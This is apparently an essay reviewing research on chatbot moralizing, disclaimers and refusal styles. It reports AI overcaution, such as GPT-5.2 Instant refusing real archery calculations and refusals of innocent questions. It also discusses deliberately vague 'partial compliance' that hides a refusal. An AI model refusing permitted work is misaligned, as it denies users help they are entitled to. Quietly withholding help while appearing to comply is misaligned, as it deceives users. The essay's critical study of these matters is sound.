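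There are few good measurements of how often current models add moral remarks to ordinary answers. Pasch found ethical disclaimers in about 1.2% of Chatbot Arena replies, but that count includes legal concerns as well as moral ones. Researchers have studied medical and legal disclaimers much more thoroughly.

### How medical and legal disclaimers have changed

"I am not a doctor" is about competence rather than morality, but it is still an unrequested remark. Developers can train models to include or omit it, and its history shows what they have chosen to drop.

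In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, but not suggestions to see a doctor. The rate was 26.3% for 2022, when the only model in the sample was OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. It fell to 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

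The older disclaimers were poorly matched to risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo attached one to 80.7% of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions, where a mistake can be fatal. Models that interpreted medical images did better, adding disclaimers more often when the image showed something serious.

Sharma and colleagues want disclaimers in every medical answer, because users may mistake fluent text for advice that a clinician has approved. They also want the disclaimers to adapt to the seriousness of the case, which is the better part of the proposal. Nearly everyone who opens ChatGPT knows that it isn't a doctor. People can still forget this at the crucial moment, but the study counted disclaimers and did not test whether they affect what people do. A specific warning, such as "These two drugs together can cause internal bleeding, so ring a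 pharmacist before tonight's dose", is much more likely than a general disclaimer to tell users something they didn't know and to change what they do that evening.

By late 2026 many models had dropped the "not a doctor" disclaimer but still recommended seeing a professional. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models for advice on 19 mental health cases, each written in three versions, from the point of view of a clinician, a relative and the patient. Only 11% of the 35,055 answers contained such a disclaimer. It appeared in fewer than 2% of answers from 21 of the models but in 91% of those from Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus. Overall, 85% of answers recommended consulting a professional.

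How often models advised users to consult a professional depended partly on who was asking. Patients and relatives received this advice in 95% of answers and clinicians in 66%. Some of the advice to clinicians may have been sensible, since psychiatrists do refer patients to one another, but much of it presumably told them to seek expertise they already had. Claude Opus 4.5 gave it to clinicians 18% of the time and to patients 86% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it to both at almost the same rate (93% and 94%). A model can evidently adjust to what its user is likely to know. All these rates may be somewhat high, because the LLM judge found such advice in 85% of the answers in a validation sample, while human coders found it in 74%.

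We shouldn't combine the two medical studies into one trend. GPT-3.5 Turbo included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers to Sharma and colleagues' mental health questions, but in only 12% of its answers to Flathers and colleagues' patients. The two teams may have used different versions of the model, but a gap that large suggests the rate depends heavily on the questions.

In law, the evidence that warnings are becoming less common is weaker, and the case for some warnings is stronger. Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested 23 models on situations from 65 court cases in which people had relied on unqualified legal help. The models referred users to a lawyer or legal aid organization in 81% of replies. Newer models did so less often, but the trend was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.077). The drop within conversations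 was clearer, with referrals becoming less common after the first reply in 22 of the 23 models, typically by about 13 percentage points.

Escher and colleagues also asked four attorneys to review ten conversations each. The attorneys objected to several omissions that users could not have spotted. One model advised an injured person to threaten an insurer with a complaint to the regulator, which an attorney said might count as extortion. Other models listed immigration forms without the other documents an application needs, which could lead the authorities to reject it. A general reminder to consult a lawyer would not have alerted the user to either problem. Warnings this specific easily pass the test for useful remarks, and a developer who cuts moralizing from a model's answers has to take care to keep them.

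### The case of GPT-5.3 Instant

OpenAI tried to correct both faults in ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. On 3 March 2026 it updated ChatGPT's most-used model to GPT-5.3 Instant, promising fewer moralizing preambles. OpenAI said the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could be "overly cautious or preachy" and make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT’s New Update Will ‘Reduce the Cringe’ Factor*, people on Reddit had described feeling "infantilized" when the chatbot treated a plain request for information as a sign of panic, and some had cancelled their subscriptions.

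OpenAI published pairs of replies to show the difference. In one pair, a user asked for help with trajectory calculations for "a really long-distance archery scenario". GPT-5.2 Instant agreed to explain the physics but declined to help with hitting a real target at long range, because that could "meaningfully increase weapon effectiveness". It offered to use fictional numbers or build a simulator for a story. It then asked whether the user had a game, a story, a physics lesson or real archery in mind, but the question had little bearing on the help, since it said it could give "a safe version" either way.

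GPT-5.3 Instant's reply was yes, followed by a request for the bow's draw weight, the arrow's mass and the wind. In the example it then gave, an arrow leaving at 300 feet per second would fly about 845 metres without air resistance, and more realistically 200 to 350 metres.

Archers normally shoot at distant targets, and the user had given no hint of wanting to hit anything else. The older reply was partly an over-refusal, since it declined to do calculations for a real bow. Yet both replies contained the same formula for range, *R* = *v*² sin(2*θ*) / *g*, where *v* is the arrow's speed, *θ* the launch angle and *g* the acceleration due to gravity. Anyone with bad intentions could have put a real arrow's speed into it, so the long preamble protected nobody, and the archer had to read it before reaching the formula.

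The other pair of replies concerned assumptions about emotion. To the question "why can't i find love in san francisco", GPT-5.2 Instant began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." The user hadn't suggested being broken. OpenAI said that GPT-5.3 Instant "jumps straight into the answer" without that statement, but this is only partly true. The new reply opened with the point that smart, attractive people also struggle there, usually not because there is "something wrong with them". It later included the line "You might not be the problem" and ended its diagnosis with "Not a personal failure." The reassurance was less personal and more spread out, but it still addressed a worry the user had not expressed.

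OpenAI chose these examples itself and published no measurement of preachiness with them. The announcement gave figures only for factual accuracy. On questions in fields such as medicine and law, false statements fell by 26.8% when the model could search the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026), the safety report for the release, covered disallowed content, conversations about mental health, and performance on medical questions. Its main safety measure was whether a reply broke the company's content rules, so a long lecture or a needless refusal would pass.

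On that measure, GPT-5.3 Instant did slightly worse overall than its predecessor, with declines on sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI saw no increase in bad self-harm replies when it tried the model with real users. The card does not connect the declines to the change in tone, but they are a reason to measure the two together. On the medical tests, the new model was 4.4 points better at asking for important missing information but 10.1 points worse at seeking context before referring someone elsewhere.

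Outside evidence doesn't show whether the change worked. Li and colleagues did not test GPT-5.2, so their figures can't be used to compare before and after the change, even for refusals.

It is also unclear whether later models kept the change. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.5 Instant* (2026) announced a new default model on 5 May, two months later, with "a more natural conversational tone" and more concise answers. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-5.5 Instant as ChatGPT’s New Default Model* reports that the new model used about 30% fewer words, which leaves less room for preambles. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes the release note for a further update, according to which replies would be easier to read and "more natural in everyday conversations". These statements are compatible with keeping the change, but they concern length and naturalness, not moralizing.

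OpenAI's later models seem to refer users to professionals more often on medical questions than on legal ones. In Flathers and colleagues' tests, nearly every answer from the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models advised patients to see a professional, and almost none included a disclaimer that the model was not a doctor. In Escher and colleagues' legal test, the model that OpenAI offers developers as "chat-latest" referred users to a lawyer or legal aid in 38.8% of replies, the lowest rate of the 23 models tested.

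## How users rate different kinds of refusal

Li and colleagues counted phrases, while other researchers have asked people to rate refusals or inferred their preferences from votes. People would rather have an answer, but when they can't have one, they prefer a refusal that offers something else, such as a reason, a suggestion or some general information. It is much harder to tell from these studies whether people mind the moralizing, because the refusals they compare differ in both tone and how much they tell the user.

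In an early experiment, *As an AI language model, I cannot*, Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024) compared four styles of denial: a brief no (the baseline), an explanation of what the model was unable to do (factual), an explanation of why the request was inappropriate (opinionated), and a suggestion of something else (diverting). One study used requests beyond the model's technical abilities, and the other used requests that its policies ruled out. Participants found the baseline significantly more frustrating, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked the diverting style.

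The opinionated denial is the closest of the four to a lecture. If people prefer it to a brief no, they may not mind hearing an opinion of their request, or they may dislike the opinion but still prefer it to no reason at all. Comparing it with the factual denial doesn't fully show which is true, because the two give different reasons.

### Five replies to the same question

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, adapted three of these styles for a larger experiment with 480 people in the United States. They compared five replies:

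- A *direct refusal* declines and says no more, as in "I can't answer that."
- An *explained refusal* declines and gives a reason.
- A *redirection* declines and offers information on a related, safer topic.
- *Partial compliance* gives general information on the topic, without actionable detail and without saying that anything is withheld.
- *Full compliance* answers the question.

Each participant used four chatbots, one each for dangerous topics, offensive language, false information and privacy. They asked each chatbot two questions, and the researchers assigned a motive to every question. For example, someone asking "What's the best way to recover deleted messages from a phone?" might be helping a relative who had lost family photos and messages, or might want to expose another person's private conversations. Each chatbot answered one question fully and gave some form of refusal to the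 other. The researchers rotated the four forms of refusal so that every participant saw all four, each on a different subject. Participants rated the replies, which GPT-4o had written in advance, on seven-point scales as they went along. Each person rated eight replies, for a total of 3,840.

These are the average ratings implied by the published regression. Higher scores are better in the first three columns and worse in the last two.

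| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.52 | 5.96 | 5.35 | 2.30 | 1.88 |
| Partial compliance | 4.11 | 5.34 | 4.41 | 3.41 | 2.14 |
| Explained refusal | 2.84 | 4.51 | 4.25 | 4.61 | 3.08 |
| Redirection | 2.78 | 4.25 | 3.58 | 4.57 | 2.98 |
| Direct refusal | 2.07 | 3.60 | 2.72 | 5.15 | 3.46 |

Users rated full compliance highest on every measure and direct refusal lowest. Partial compliance scored below full compliance, but the drop was less than half that for direct refusal. Refusals that gave a reason scored 1.5 points higher than direct refusals for transparency but only 0.8 points higher for satisfaction, and the user still didn't get the answer.

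The study's disturbance rating comes closest to measuring how much a reply hurts. Participants said how far they felt "personally bothered, hurt, or distressed" by the way the chatbot had handled the request. Explained refusals scored 0.4 points lower than direct ones, even though some of the explanations probably sounded suspicious of the user. The researchers' instructions to GPT-4o included a sample explanation that an answer "could potentially enable harmful activities", and the questions included "How do vaccines work?" A reason that hints at harm may therefore hurt less than no reason. But Zheng and colleagues did not code the explanations for tone, so a few insulting ones could easily go unnoticed in the average.

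Zheng and colleagues chose questions that, like the one about vaccines, look innocent without a stated motive. Others were about inflation, balanced diets and making fire without matches. Few people expect a chatbot to refuse them. The best predictor of satisfaction was how well a reply matched what the participant thought the chatbot should share. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people gave both ratings in the same sitting, and anyone annoyed by a reply was likely to mark it down on both. The low scores for refusals partly reflect surprise at over-refusal, and a refusal to explain how to build a bomb might have scored better.

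### When the person asking means harm

Zheng and colleagues report that the assigned motive had a negligible effect on ratings. That is true of the average, but only because two opposite effects nearly cancel out. Their most detailed regression includes the motive, and recombining its coefficients gives these approximate ratings:

| Reply | Satisfaction, harmless motive | Satisfaction, harmful motive | Appropriateness, harmless motive | Appropriateness, harmful motive |
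|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | 5.7 | 5.4 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| Partial compliance | 4.1 | 4.1 | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Explained refusal | 2.5 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| Redirection | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Direct refusal | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

People with a harmful motive were slightly less happy with a full answer than people with a harmless motive. They were also noticeably more tolerant of an open refusal, though they still liked the full answer best.

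Zheng and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same regression, that people with harmful motives react more negatively to refusals. They base this on separate coefficients for the motive, for its interaction with each kind of refusal, and for whether the reply was "misaligned", meaning that the chatbot refused a harmless user or helped a harmful one. But the motive and the reply together determine whether a case is misaligned, so the regression can't separate these coefficients, and many sets of values would fit the data equally well. All of these sets give the same total for each combination of motive and reply, and the table shows those totals.

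Participants only imagined motives such as exposing a stranger's messages, so they could judge a refusal without guilt. People who really meant harm may be less tolerant. Still, participants playing someone with a harmful motive rated the direct refusal 4.1 for appropriateness and 2.4 for satisfaction, which suggests that people can find a refusal appropriate without welcoming it. The direct refusal contained no moral argument, so they didn't need one to find it somewhat appropriate. Adding a reason raised the appropriateness rating by 0.7 points. The direct refusal got its lowest ratings from people with a harmless motive, who gave half the ratings in the study and would ask nearly all questions like these in real life.

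### Partial compliance and honesty

Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance as the best way to refuse, particularly when an assistant can't tell what the user intends. They argue that it keeps people safe while acknowledging their autonomy. It also avoids lecturing, since an assistant can hardly scold someone for a request it appears to grant.

One objection to partial compliance is that it is deceptive. Zheng and colleagues define it as a reply that "appears cooperative but is deliberately vague", and say that it creates "an illusion of compliance". Suppose that someone really is trying to rescue a relative's photographs, and the assistant says only that recovery depends on the device, the backups and how much time has passed. This is true, but if the assistant knows the steps and has decided not to give them, the user may conclude that no better advice exists and give up on the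 photographs. An open refusal, such as "I can't take you through this", might at least have prompted them to try a repair shop. It would also have given them the chance to object that the assistant had misunderstood. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that models refused political questions in many different forms and suggested that this could confuse users. Partial compliance is even harder to recognize as a refusal, because it looks like an answer.

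The participants' ratings can't answer this objection, because partial compliance misled them. They rated it 4.41 for transparency, slightly higher than the 4.25 they gave to refusals that openly declined and said why. They saw only one reply to each question, so they had no full answer to compare it with. They did notice some difference. When asked how far the chatbot had done as they asked, they rated partial compliance 1.3 points below full compliance, but they rated direct refusal 4.2 points below full compliance.

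*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. The difference in satisfaction was roughly a point and a half on a five-point scale. The study showed 599 people the replies to 18 general-knowledge questions. Some replies were correct, some were plausible but false, and in most groups a few were refusals. Average satisfaction was 3.38 in the group that saw no refusals, where half the answers were false, and 3.21 in a group that saw two explained refusals and one fewer false answer. If developers went by satisfaction alone, they would train assistants to give plausible false answers instead of refusing.

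An assistant could make partial compliance more honest by giving the same general information and adding "I'll keep to the general picture here." Adults accept this from pharmacists and lawyers. We don't know how users would rate it. Redirection is open about declining and scored 1.3 points lower than partial compliance for satisfaction, but it also changes the topic. The gap could exist because users dislike reading a refusal, or because they value information about what they asked. If the information is the main reason, adding the honest label would lower satisfaction only slightly.

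### What Chatbot Arena voters reward

The participants in these experiments rated replies to researchers' questions. On Chatbot Arena, people compare replies to their own prompts and can declare a tie. Pasch analysed 49,938 of these comparisons, leaving out longer conversations so that each vote concerned a single pair of replies. The table gives the results for each kind of reply, in percentages. The last column shows how many percentage points less often each kind won than a normal reply, as estimated by a regression. The regression controls for which models were competing, what kind of reply the opponent gave, how long both replies were and how closely they matched the prompt.

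| Kind of reply | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against a normal reply | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36 | 33 | 31 | | |
| Ethical disclaimer | 38 | 34 | 28 | 27 | 7.3 |
| Technical disclaimer | 30 | 39 | 31 | 25 | 9.8 |
| Technical refusal | 16 | 46 | 39 | 13 | 21.4 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 | 51 | 41 | 4 | 37.5 |

Because ties are so common, a normal reply wins only 36% of the time. Technical refusals win less than half as often as normal replies, and ethical refusals win half as often as technical ones.

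Pasch suggests that users find ethical refusals patronizing because they seem to judge the person, whereas a technical refusal only states a limit. That may well be part of the reason, but the competing reply also matters. If a user asks for today's gold price and one model says it has no access to live data, the other has either said the same or made up a number, so the honest refusal has a fair chance of winning the vote. If a user asks for a rude limerick and one model declines on grounds of decency, the other may have written it, and a voter could choose the limerick without feeling patronized. The regression controls for whether the competing reply was a refusal, but not for its quality.

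Users were somewhat more forgiving when the refusal had an obvious justification. Pasch ran the prompts that had drawn ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation filter, which looks for content such as hate, violence and illegal activity. It flagged only 30% of them. Refusals of flagged prompts won 11% of the time and refusals of the rest won 7%. The remaining 70% included light-hearted jokes and questions about cheating in video games, so many of those refusals were probably over-refusals. It would be wrong to count them all as such, because a filter can miss a dangerous request in bland wording. For prompts about illegal activity, the win rate rose to 15%. (The rates for some other categories are less reliable. Those for sexual and violent content are identical in every column, although one group has 42 prompts and the other 234, which looks like a copying error.)

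Even with a 15% win rate, a justified refusal loses far more often than it wins. Chatbot Arena's users are also volunteers, and some presumably come to see what they can get a model to say. They may resent a refusal more than the average person who wants help with a spreadsheet.

### The puzzle of the popular disclaimer

Replies with ethical disclaimers, such as the one that declined to promote betting but then gave the gambler the formula, won 38% of their matchups, a higher rate than normal replies. This may not mean that users like moral commentary.

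This happens because a prompt that leads one model to add an ethical disclaimer often leads the other to refuse outright, and nearly anything beats a refusal. Pasch found that disclaimers win 27% of the time against normal replies. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose they win 60% of the time against refusals, and a third of their opponents refuse. Their overall win rate would then be (2/3 × 27) + (1/3 × 60) = 38%. Normal replies mostly face other normal replies, so they get fewer of these easy wins.

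The advantage disappears when the comparison is with normal replies alone, and the regression estimates a penalty of about 7 percentage points for an ethical disclaimer. This is the best available estimate of how much unrequested ethical comment lowers users' ratings of an answer, but it is rough. Pasch's category includes legal cautions, some of which users may have welcomed, and answers that were vaguer or more hypothetical than they would otherwise have been. A voter who marked down such a reply may have objected to the remark about gambling or to a weak formula.

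Replies that begin with a technical disclaimer, such as "I cannot predict the lineup for sure", lost about 10 points even though the disclaimer contains no moral comment. The difference between this penalty and the one for ethical disclaimers is small enough to be chance. If moral comment were especially irritating, we might have expected ethical disclaimers to do clearly worse. Perhaps people dislike any preamble before an answer. Or perhaps moral comment does irritate them more, but ethical disclaimers come with better answers than technical ones, which by definition appear where the model lacks information. We can't tell which from votes alone.

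### Why longer refusals do better

Pasch also asked whether the wording of a refusal affected its win rate. He used two measures that are quick to compute, the length of the reply and its similarity in meaning to the user's prompt. A stock apology is short and has little to do with the prompt. Among ethical refusals, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a win rate 9 points higher, and the same increase in similarity with one 1.6 points higher. Length made no significant difference to the win rate of technical refusals.

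Since a lecture makes a refusal longer, this might seem to be evidence that users like lectures. There are several reasons to doubt it.

A refusal can be longer because it explains the problem, suggests an alternative, gives some safe information or criticizes the user's morals. Suppose a useful alternative raises a refusal's win rate by 12 points and a moral remark lowers it by 3. A refusal with both will do 9 points better than one with neither. Someone who knew only the lengths of the two replies would see the 9-point gain but couldn't tell that the moral remark had lowered it by 3.

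Real refusals tend to combine criticism of the request with an offer of other help. Li and colleagues found that the average model did each in most of its refusals, so many refusals must have done both. Only 3% of refusals led up to the "no" with an excuse or explanation, a common way for people to soften a refusal. If users prefer a long refusal from another model to GPT-4o's stock apology, they are often choosing a response with both criticism and an offer of help over one with neither.

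Length also helps replies that contain no refusal. Across all the comparisons, one standard deviation more length went with a win rate 7.9 points higher, almost as much as the 9 points for ethical refusals alone. Arena voters seem to take length as a sign of effort in any reply, including a refusal. The 9-point figure exaggerates the effect of a few extra sentences. Pasch appears to have standardized length across all replies, and refusals vary in length much less than answers do, so a full standard deviation is a lot of extra text for a refusal.

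Pasch acknowledges that length and similarity are coarse measures, and suggests that future work examine tone and politeness directly. For now, the results probably mean that users dislike curt refusals. They may want the information in the extra sentences, or they may like that the assistant seems to have made an effort. Ethical commentary is the least likely reason users prefer longer refusals, so the results give developers little reason to add it.

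### The missing comparison

None of these three studies compares the same refusal with and without moralizing while keeping the information constant. The comparison would be simple enough to make. Take the user who wanted to read a flatmate's messages, and show different people one of these replies:

- *Plain:* "I can't help you read your flatmate's messages without their agreement. I can help you work out what to say to them."
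- *Moralizing:* the same two sentences, with "Spying on someone you live with is a betrayal" between them.
- *Padded:* the same two sentences, with "This applies to phones, tablets and computers alike" between them.

All three replies make the same decision, give the same reason and offer the same help. Comparing the moralizing version with the padded one, which is nearly the same length, would show the effect of the moral remark, and comparing the padded version with the plain one would show the effect of length. With a few dozen requests, some harmless and some not, an experiment about the size of Zheng and colleagues' could detect a moderate effect. No published experiment seems to have used this design, though some work from 2026 comes close.

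Nahar and colleagues varied the wording of refusals, but to test the effect of giving a reason rather than the effect of tone. All their refusals began with "I'm (or I am) unable to answer that question". Some participants saw only that sentence, while others were also told that the system couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. When 2 of the 18 replies were refusals, adding a reason raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When 4 of the 18 were refusals, satisfaction rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which could have been chance. A reason makes an occasional refusal more acceptable, but it seems to help less when refusals are frequent.

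The result supports giving reasons and shows that a short reason can be enough. It doesn't bear directly on moralizing, because both reasons were about the state of the evidence and neither included criticism of the question.

If the missing experiment on tone used satisfaction ratings, it could fail to show a difference between plain and moralizing refusals. Unexplained refusals already scored 1.23 on a scale that starts at 1, so people could hardly rate a moralizing version lower, even if it made them much angrier. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that tone doesn't matter. It would be better to ask people whether they felt judged, or to show them both refusals and ask which they would rather have received. The Arena votes have a similar weakness, because refusals already lose or tie against normal replies 96% of the time, so rudeness could hardly lower their results.

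Qin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, studied the refusals whose content comes closest to lecturing. They built a chatbot that refused ordinary requests from 22 creative writers, such as outlining a story or polishing a paragraph, to see whether refusals might prompt the writers to rely less on AI. Each refusal included a factual explanation of what an AI lacks, an opinion on why asking an AI for this was inappropriate, and three suggestions for things to do instead. The writers saw refusals in a standard tone and in four others, one of which was openly critical. One critical reply began "No. I'm not here to spoon-feed your narrative laziness".

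The writers all wanted both explanations and alternatives, but disagreed about almost everything else. Those who thought of AI as a tool preferred the factual explanation and heard the opinionated one as "scolding". Those who wanted something closer to a collaborator could find an opinionated explanation "caring", because it was about good writing practice in general. They objected to remarks about themselves, and found the accusation of laziness too "personal". A few enjoyed the abuse and said it made them want to prove the chatbot wrong.

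These reactions fit Goffman's test for disagreement that spares face, since an opinion about how stories get written threatens the writer's self-image less than an opinion about the writer's laziness. The study supports only cautious conclusions, though. The writers were aged 20 to 33, they had volunteered to discuss their use of AI, and the opinions concerned craft, where many of them already half agreed with the chatbot. Being told that it is inappropriate to ask a machine for a plot is also milder than being told that one's plot is inappropriate. And because every refusal contained all three elements, the study can't show how writers would have reacted to any one of them alone.

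Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, varied the style in which a chatbot corrected something a user intended to do. This design isolates manner more directly, but a correction is not a refusal, and the user can still ignore it.

Judging by Qin and colleagues' writers, the missing experiment may not produce a single answer. Suppose two thirds of users rate the moralizing refusal half a point lower than the padded one, and a third rate it a full point higher. The average difference would be zero, but most users would still be worse off with the moralizing version. Researchers would need to report how many people minded the remark, and how much, as well as the average.

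## Effects on trust and autonomy

Suppose an assistant works out a tax deduction for a plumber and adds that decent people pay their fair share. The plumber may still trust its arithmetic but wonder whether it is acting in their interest, and may resent being pressured about a legal deduction. A satisfaction score would not distinguish between the plumber's trust in the assistant's competence, trust in its goodwill, and sense of being free to decide.

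User studies of refusals provide little evidence on whether people think a chatbot means well or leaves decisions to them. Zheng and colleagues asked participants about neither. Their questions covered helpfulness, which is some indication of competence, along with satisfaction, transparency, frustration, disturbance, willingness to use the chatbot again, how far it had complied and how appropriately it had behaved.

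Research on public health messages offers better tools. As van Meurs, Oude Groeniger and colleagues (2022) explain in *Receptive to an authoritative voice?*, people often judge a source by its competence, trustworthiness and benevolence (goodwill). To measure the sense of freedom, researchers commonly ask how far people agree with four statements: that a message threatened their freedom to choose, and that it tried to make a decision for them, to manipulate them and to pressure them. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, used all four. The manipulation item also touches on goodwill, so the scale doesn't completely separate goodwill from the sense of freedom.

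### How reactance works

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory of why people resist pressure. *Reactance* is the urge to win back a freedom that seems under threat. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, describes four parts of the theory. Here they are applied to the gambler, who this time gets the betting formula along with a homily:

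1. *Freedom.* The gambler believes that betting is allowed and that they could do it. Nobody can threaten a freedom that a person doesn't believe they have.
2. *Threat.* Anything that makes the freedom harder to exercise is a threat. "You should not be betting" qualifies, and so to some extent does any attempt at persuasion.
3. *Reactance.* The gambler gets angry and starts arguing back, perhaps silently ("it's my money"). The more the freedom matters to them, the stronger the reaction.
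4. *Restoration.* The gambler may place a bet they had been unsure about, which researchers call a *boomerang effect*. Less directly, they may come to like betting more, deny that they have a problem, play poker instead, or write the assistant off as a prig.

The first step helps explain why people mind some refusals much more than others. Someone who never expected a chatbot to write malware loses no freedom when it declines, but someone refused an explanation of how vaccines work does lose one. The theory also suggests why moralizing could make a refusal worse. Besides closing off one source of help, a moralizing refusal challenges the user's freedom to do the thing at all.

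Early researchers inferred reactance from behaviour. The encyclopedia entry *Reactance Theory* describes an experiment by Worchel and Brehm in which people were more likely to adopt a position when a speaker explicitly told them that they could not. Brehm doubted that anyone could measure reactance itself. In 2005 Dillard and Shen tested four models of it, and the best-fitting one treated anger and negative thoughts as a single, intertwined reaction. Researchers now usually measure both and also ask about threats to freedom, because a message can anger readers for other reasons, such as its spelling.

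### What forceful and blaming messages do

*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) combines the results of 33 studies. Language that threatens freedom, such as "you must", correlated at .21 with anger, .17 with negative thoughts and .20 with reactance. (A correlation of .20 corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between two groups of equal size.) Anger correlated at −.23 with persuasion. If anger were the only route from forceful wording to resistance, the correlation between forceful wording and persuasion would be .21 × −.23, or about −.05, which is tiny. Forceful wording tends to annoy people, but the annoyance accounts for very little resistance.

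*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants and found that results varied widely between studies. According to *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026), a news report on that analysis, the number of forceful features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted. Counting the offending phrases in a chatbot's lecture may therefore be a poor way to judge how badly people will react to it.

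Most of these experiments tested commands, which need not contain moral criticism. The most relevant evidence on blame comes from *The cost of attributing moral blame* (Shulman, Shnitzer-Akuka and Reifen-Tagar, 2021). In its first study, 301 Israeli meat-eaters read a flyer about the suffering of farm animals. One version was titled "Eating meat is a violent act" and implied that readers knowingly supported the industry. The other raised the question of what the industry had to hide and implied that readers had been kept in the dark. The facts that followed were the same in both versions.

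Readers of the blaming version supported veganism less (4.16 versus 5.00 on a ten-point scale) and were less willing to change what they ate (3.77 versus 4.65). Both gaps are a little under 0.4 standard deviations. They also believed more strongly that humans are superior to animals and were less inclined to see veganism as a moral question. They remembered the facts just as well, so they had not simply stopped reading. This evidence suggests that an assistant that moralizes to make users more ethical could make them less willing to think in ethical terms.

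The first study can't show whether blaming readers did harm or absolving them helped, so Shulman and colleagues added a neutral flyer in two further studies. Two of the three studies supported the prediction that blame makes people defensive, as did the combined results. None of them demonstrates a boomerang effect, in which a message pushes people away from the view it promotes. The blamed readers may have ended up more sympathetic to veganism than they would have been with no flyer, though less so than the other readers.

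Guilt is also an unreliable way to persuade people. *Guilt Appeals in Persuasive Communication* (2021), a meta-analysis, found that stronger guilt appeals produced more guilt (*r* = .29) and more anger (*r* = .24, from only eight results). The amount of guilt an appeal produced did not predict how much it changed attitudes or intentions.

There is good evidence on the other side. Van Meurs and colleagues showed a representative sample of 1,947 Dutch people information about sugary drinks, some of it with potentially patronizing phrases of the "Everyone should know this" kind. The patronizing wording provoked reactance on only one of seven measures, and less-educated readers did not consistently react worse, as the researchers had expected them to. In *Investigating the Effects of Threatening Language, Message Framing, and Reactance*, an experiment on organ donation with 1,350 people, more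 forceful wording raised the sense of threat by less than 0.2 standard deviations and did not change anger. Even a message that irritates part of its audience can work. Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments on messages about the scientific consensus on climate change, which some researchers feared would provoke conservatives. Overall, the messages had a small positive effect on attitudes.

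The effect of a message depends on its audience as well as its wording. *Moralizing Consent* reports field experiments at student parties, where some guests received a moral message about sexual consent and others a purely informational one. The moral message led students to think about consent in more moral terms at a club that already made a practice of stressing it, while the informational message had that effect at a club with no such practice. An assistant rarely has this kind of background information about its user.

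### When a chatbot does the correcting

Cox and colleagues tested reactance to a chatbot directly. They asked 158 people to imagine an intention that went against good advice, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure, and to tell a chatbot about it. The chatbot replied in one of three styles:

- The *direct* style said what the person should not do and what they should do instead.
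- The *polite* style made a suggestion, often with a reason or an acknowledgement that the choice was theirs.
- The *verbal leakage* style let some disapproval slip and then softened it, as in "you're opting for a um, perhaps not the most health-conscious choice".

The table gives average ratings on seven-point scales. Its last row shows the share of written answers in which participants said they would change their plans.

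| | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Would change plans | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The direct and polite styles differed in perceived threat by 0.77 standard deviations, roughly twice what we would expect from research on human messages. One participant wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing that it was right.

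The third style is most relevant to lecturing because it hints at a judgement of the user. It caused as much anger and sense of threat as a flat order did, so softening a reproach may not prevent these reactions. Some participants enjoyed the teasing, but one who received dietary advice felt shamed and said they would probably not eat at all. In a complaint about a comment on a purchase, one participant said they had not needed "a lesson on spending" and would have asked for one if they had, an objection that could apply to most unrequested comments.

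There are reasons to discount these results somewhat. No participant's actual dinner was at stake, and even the direct chatbot scored well below the midpoint for threat, so most people did not feel coerced. Many of the polite messages gave a reason and most of the direct ones did not, which may explain part of the gap. The analysis also seems to treat each person's two sets of ratings as coming from different people, which makes the differences between styles look more certain than they are.

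### The autonomy objection

A person can object to a lecture without being angry about it. The autonomy objection is a moral argument that some choices belong to the person making them, and that an assistant treats an adult as unable to weigh them when it offers a moral judgment nobody asked for.

A lecturing tone can treat a user badly even when it leaves all his options open. Suppose a man of 60 asks which motorbike would suit a beginner, a choice that affects almost no one but him. The assistant can help him decide by mentioning that new riders crash more often and that a training course helps. If it tells him that he ought to consider whether this is a responsible way to spend his retirement, it starts to make the decision for him, with much less information than he has. He can ignore the remark and buy the bike, but he still has reason to object to it, just as most of us would object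 to a waiter who disapproved of our order, even if he then brought the food.

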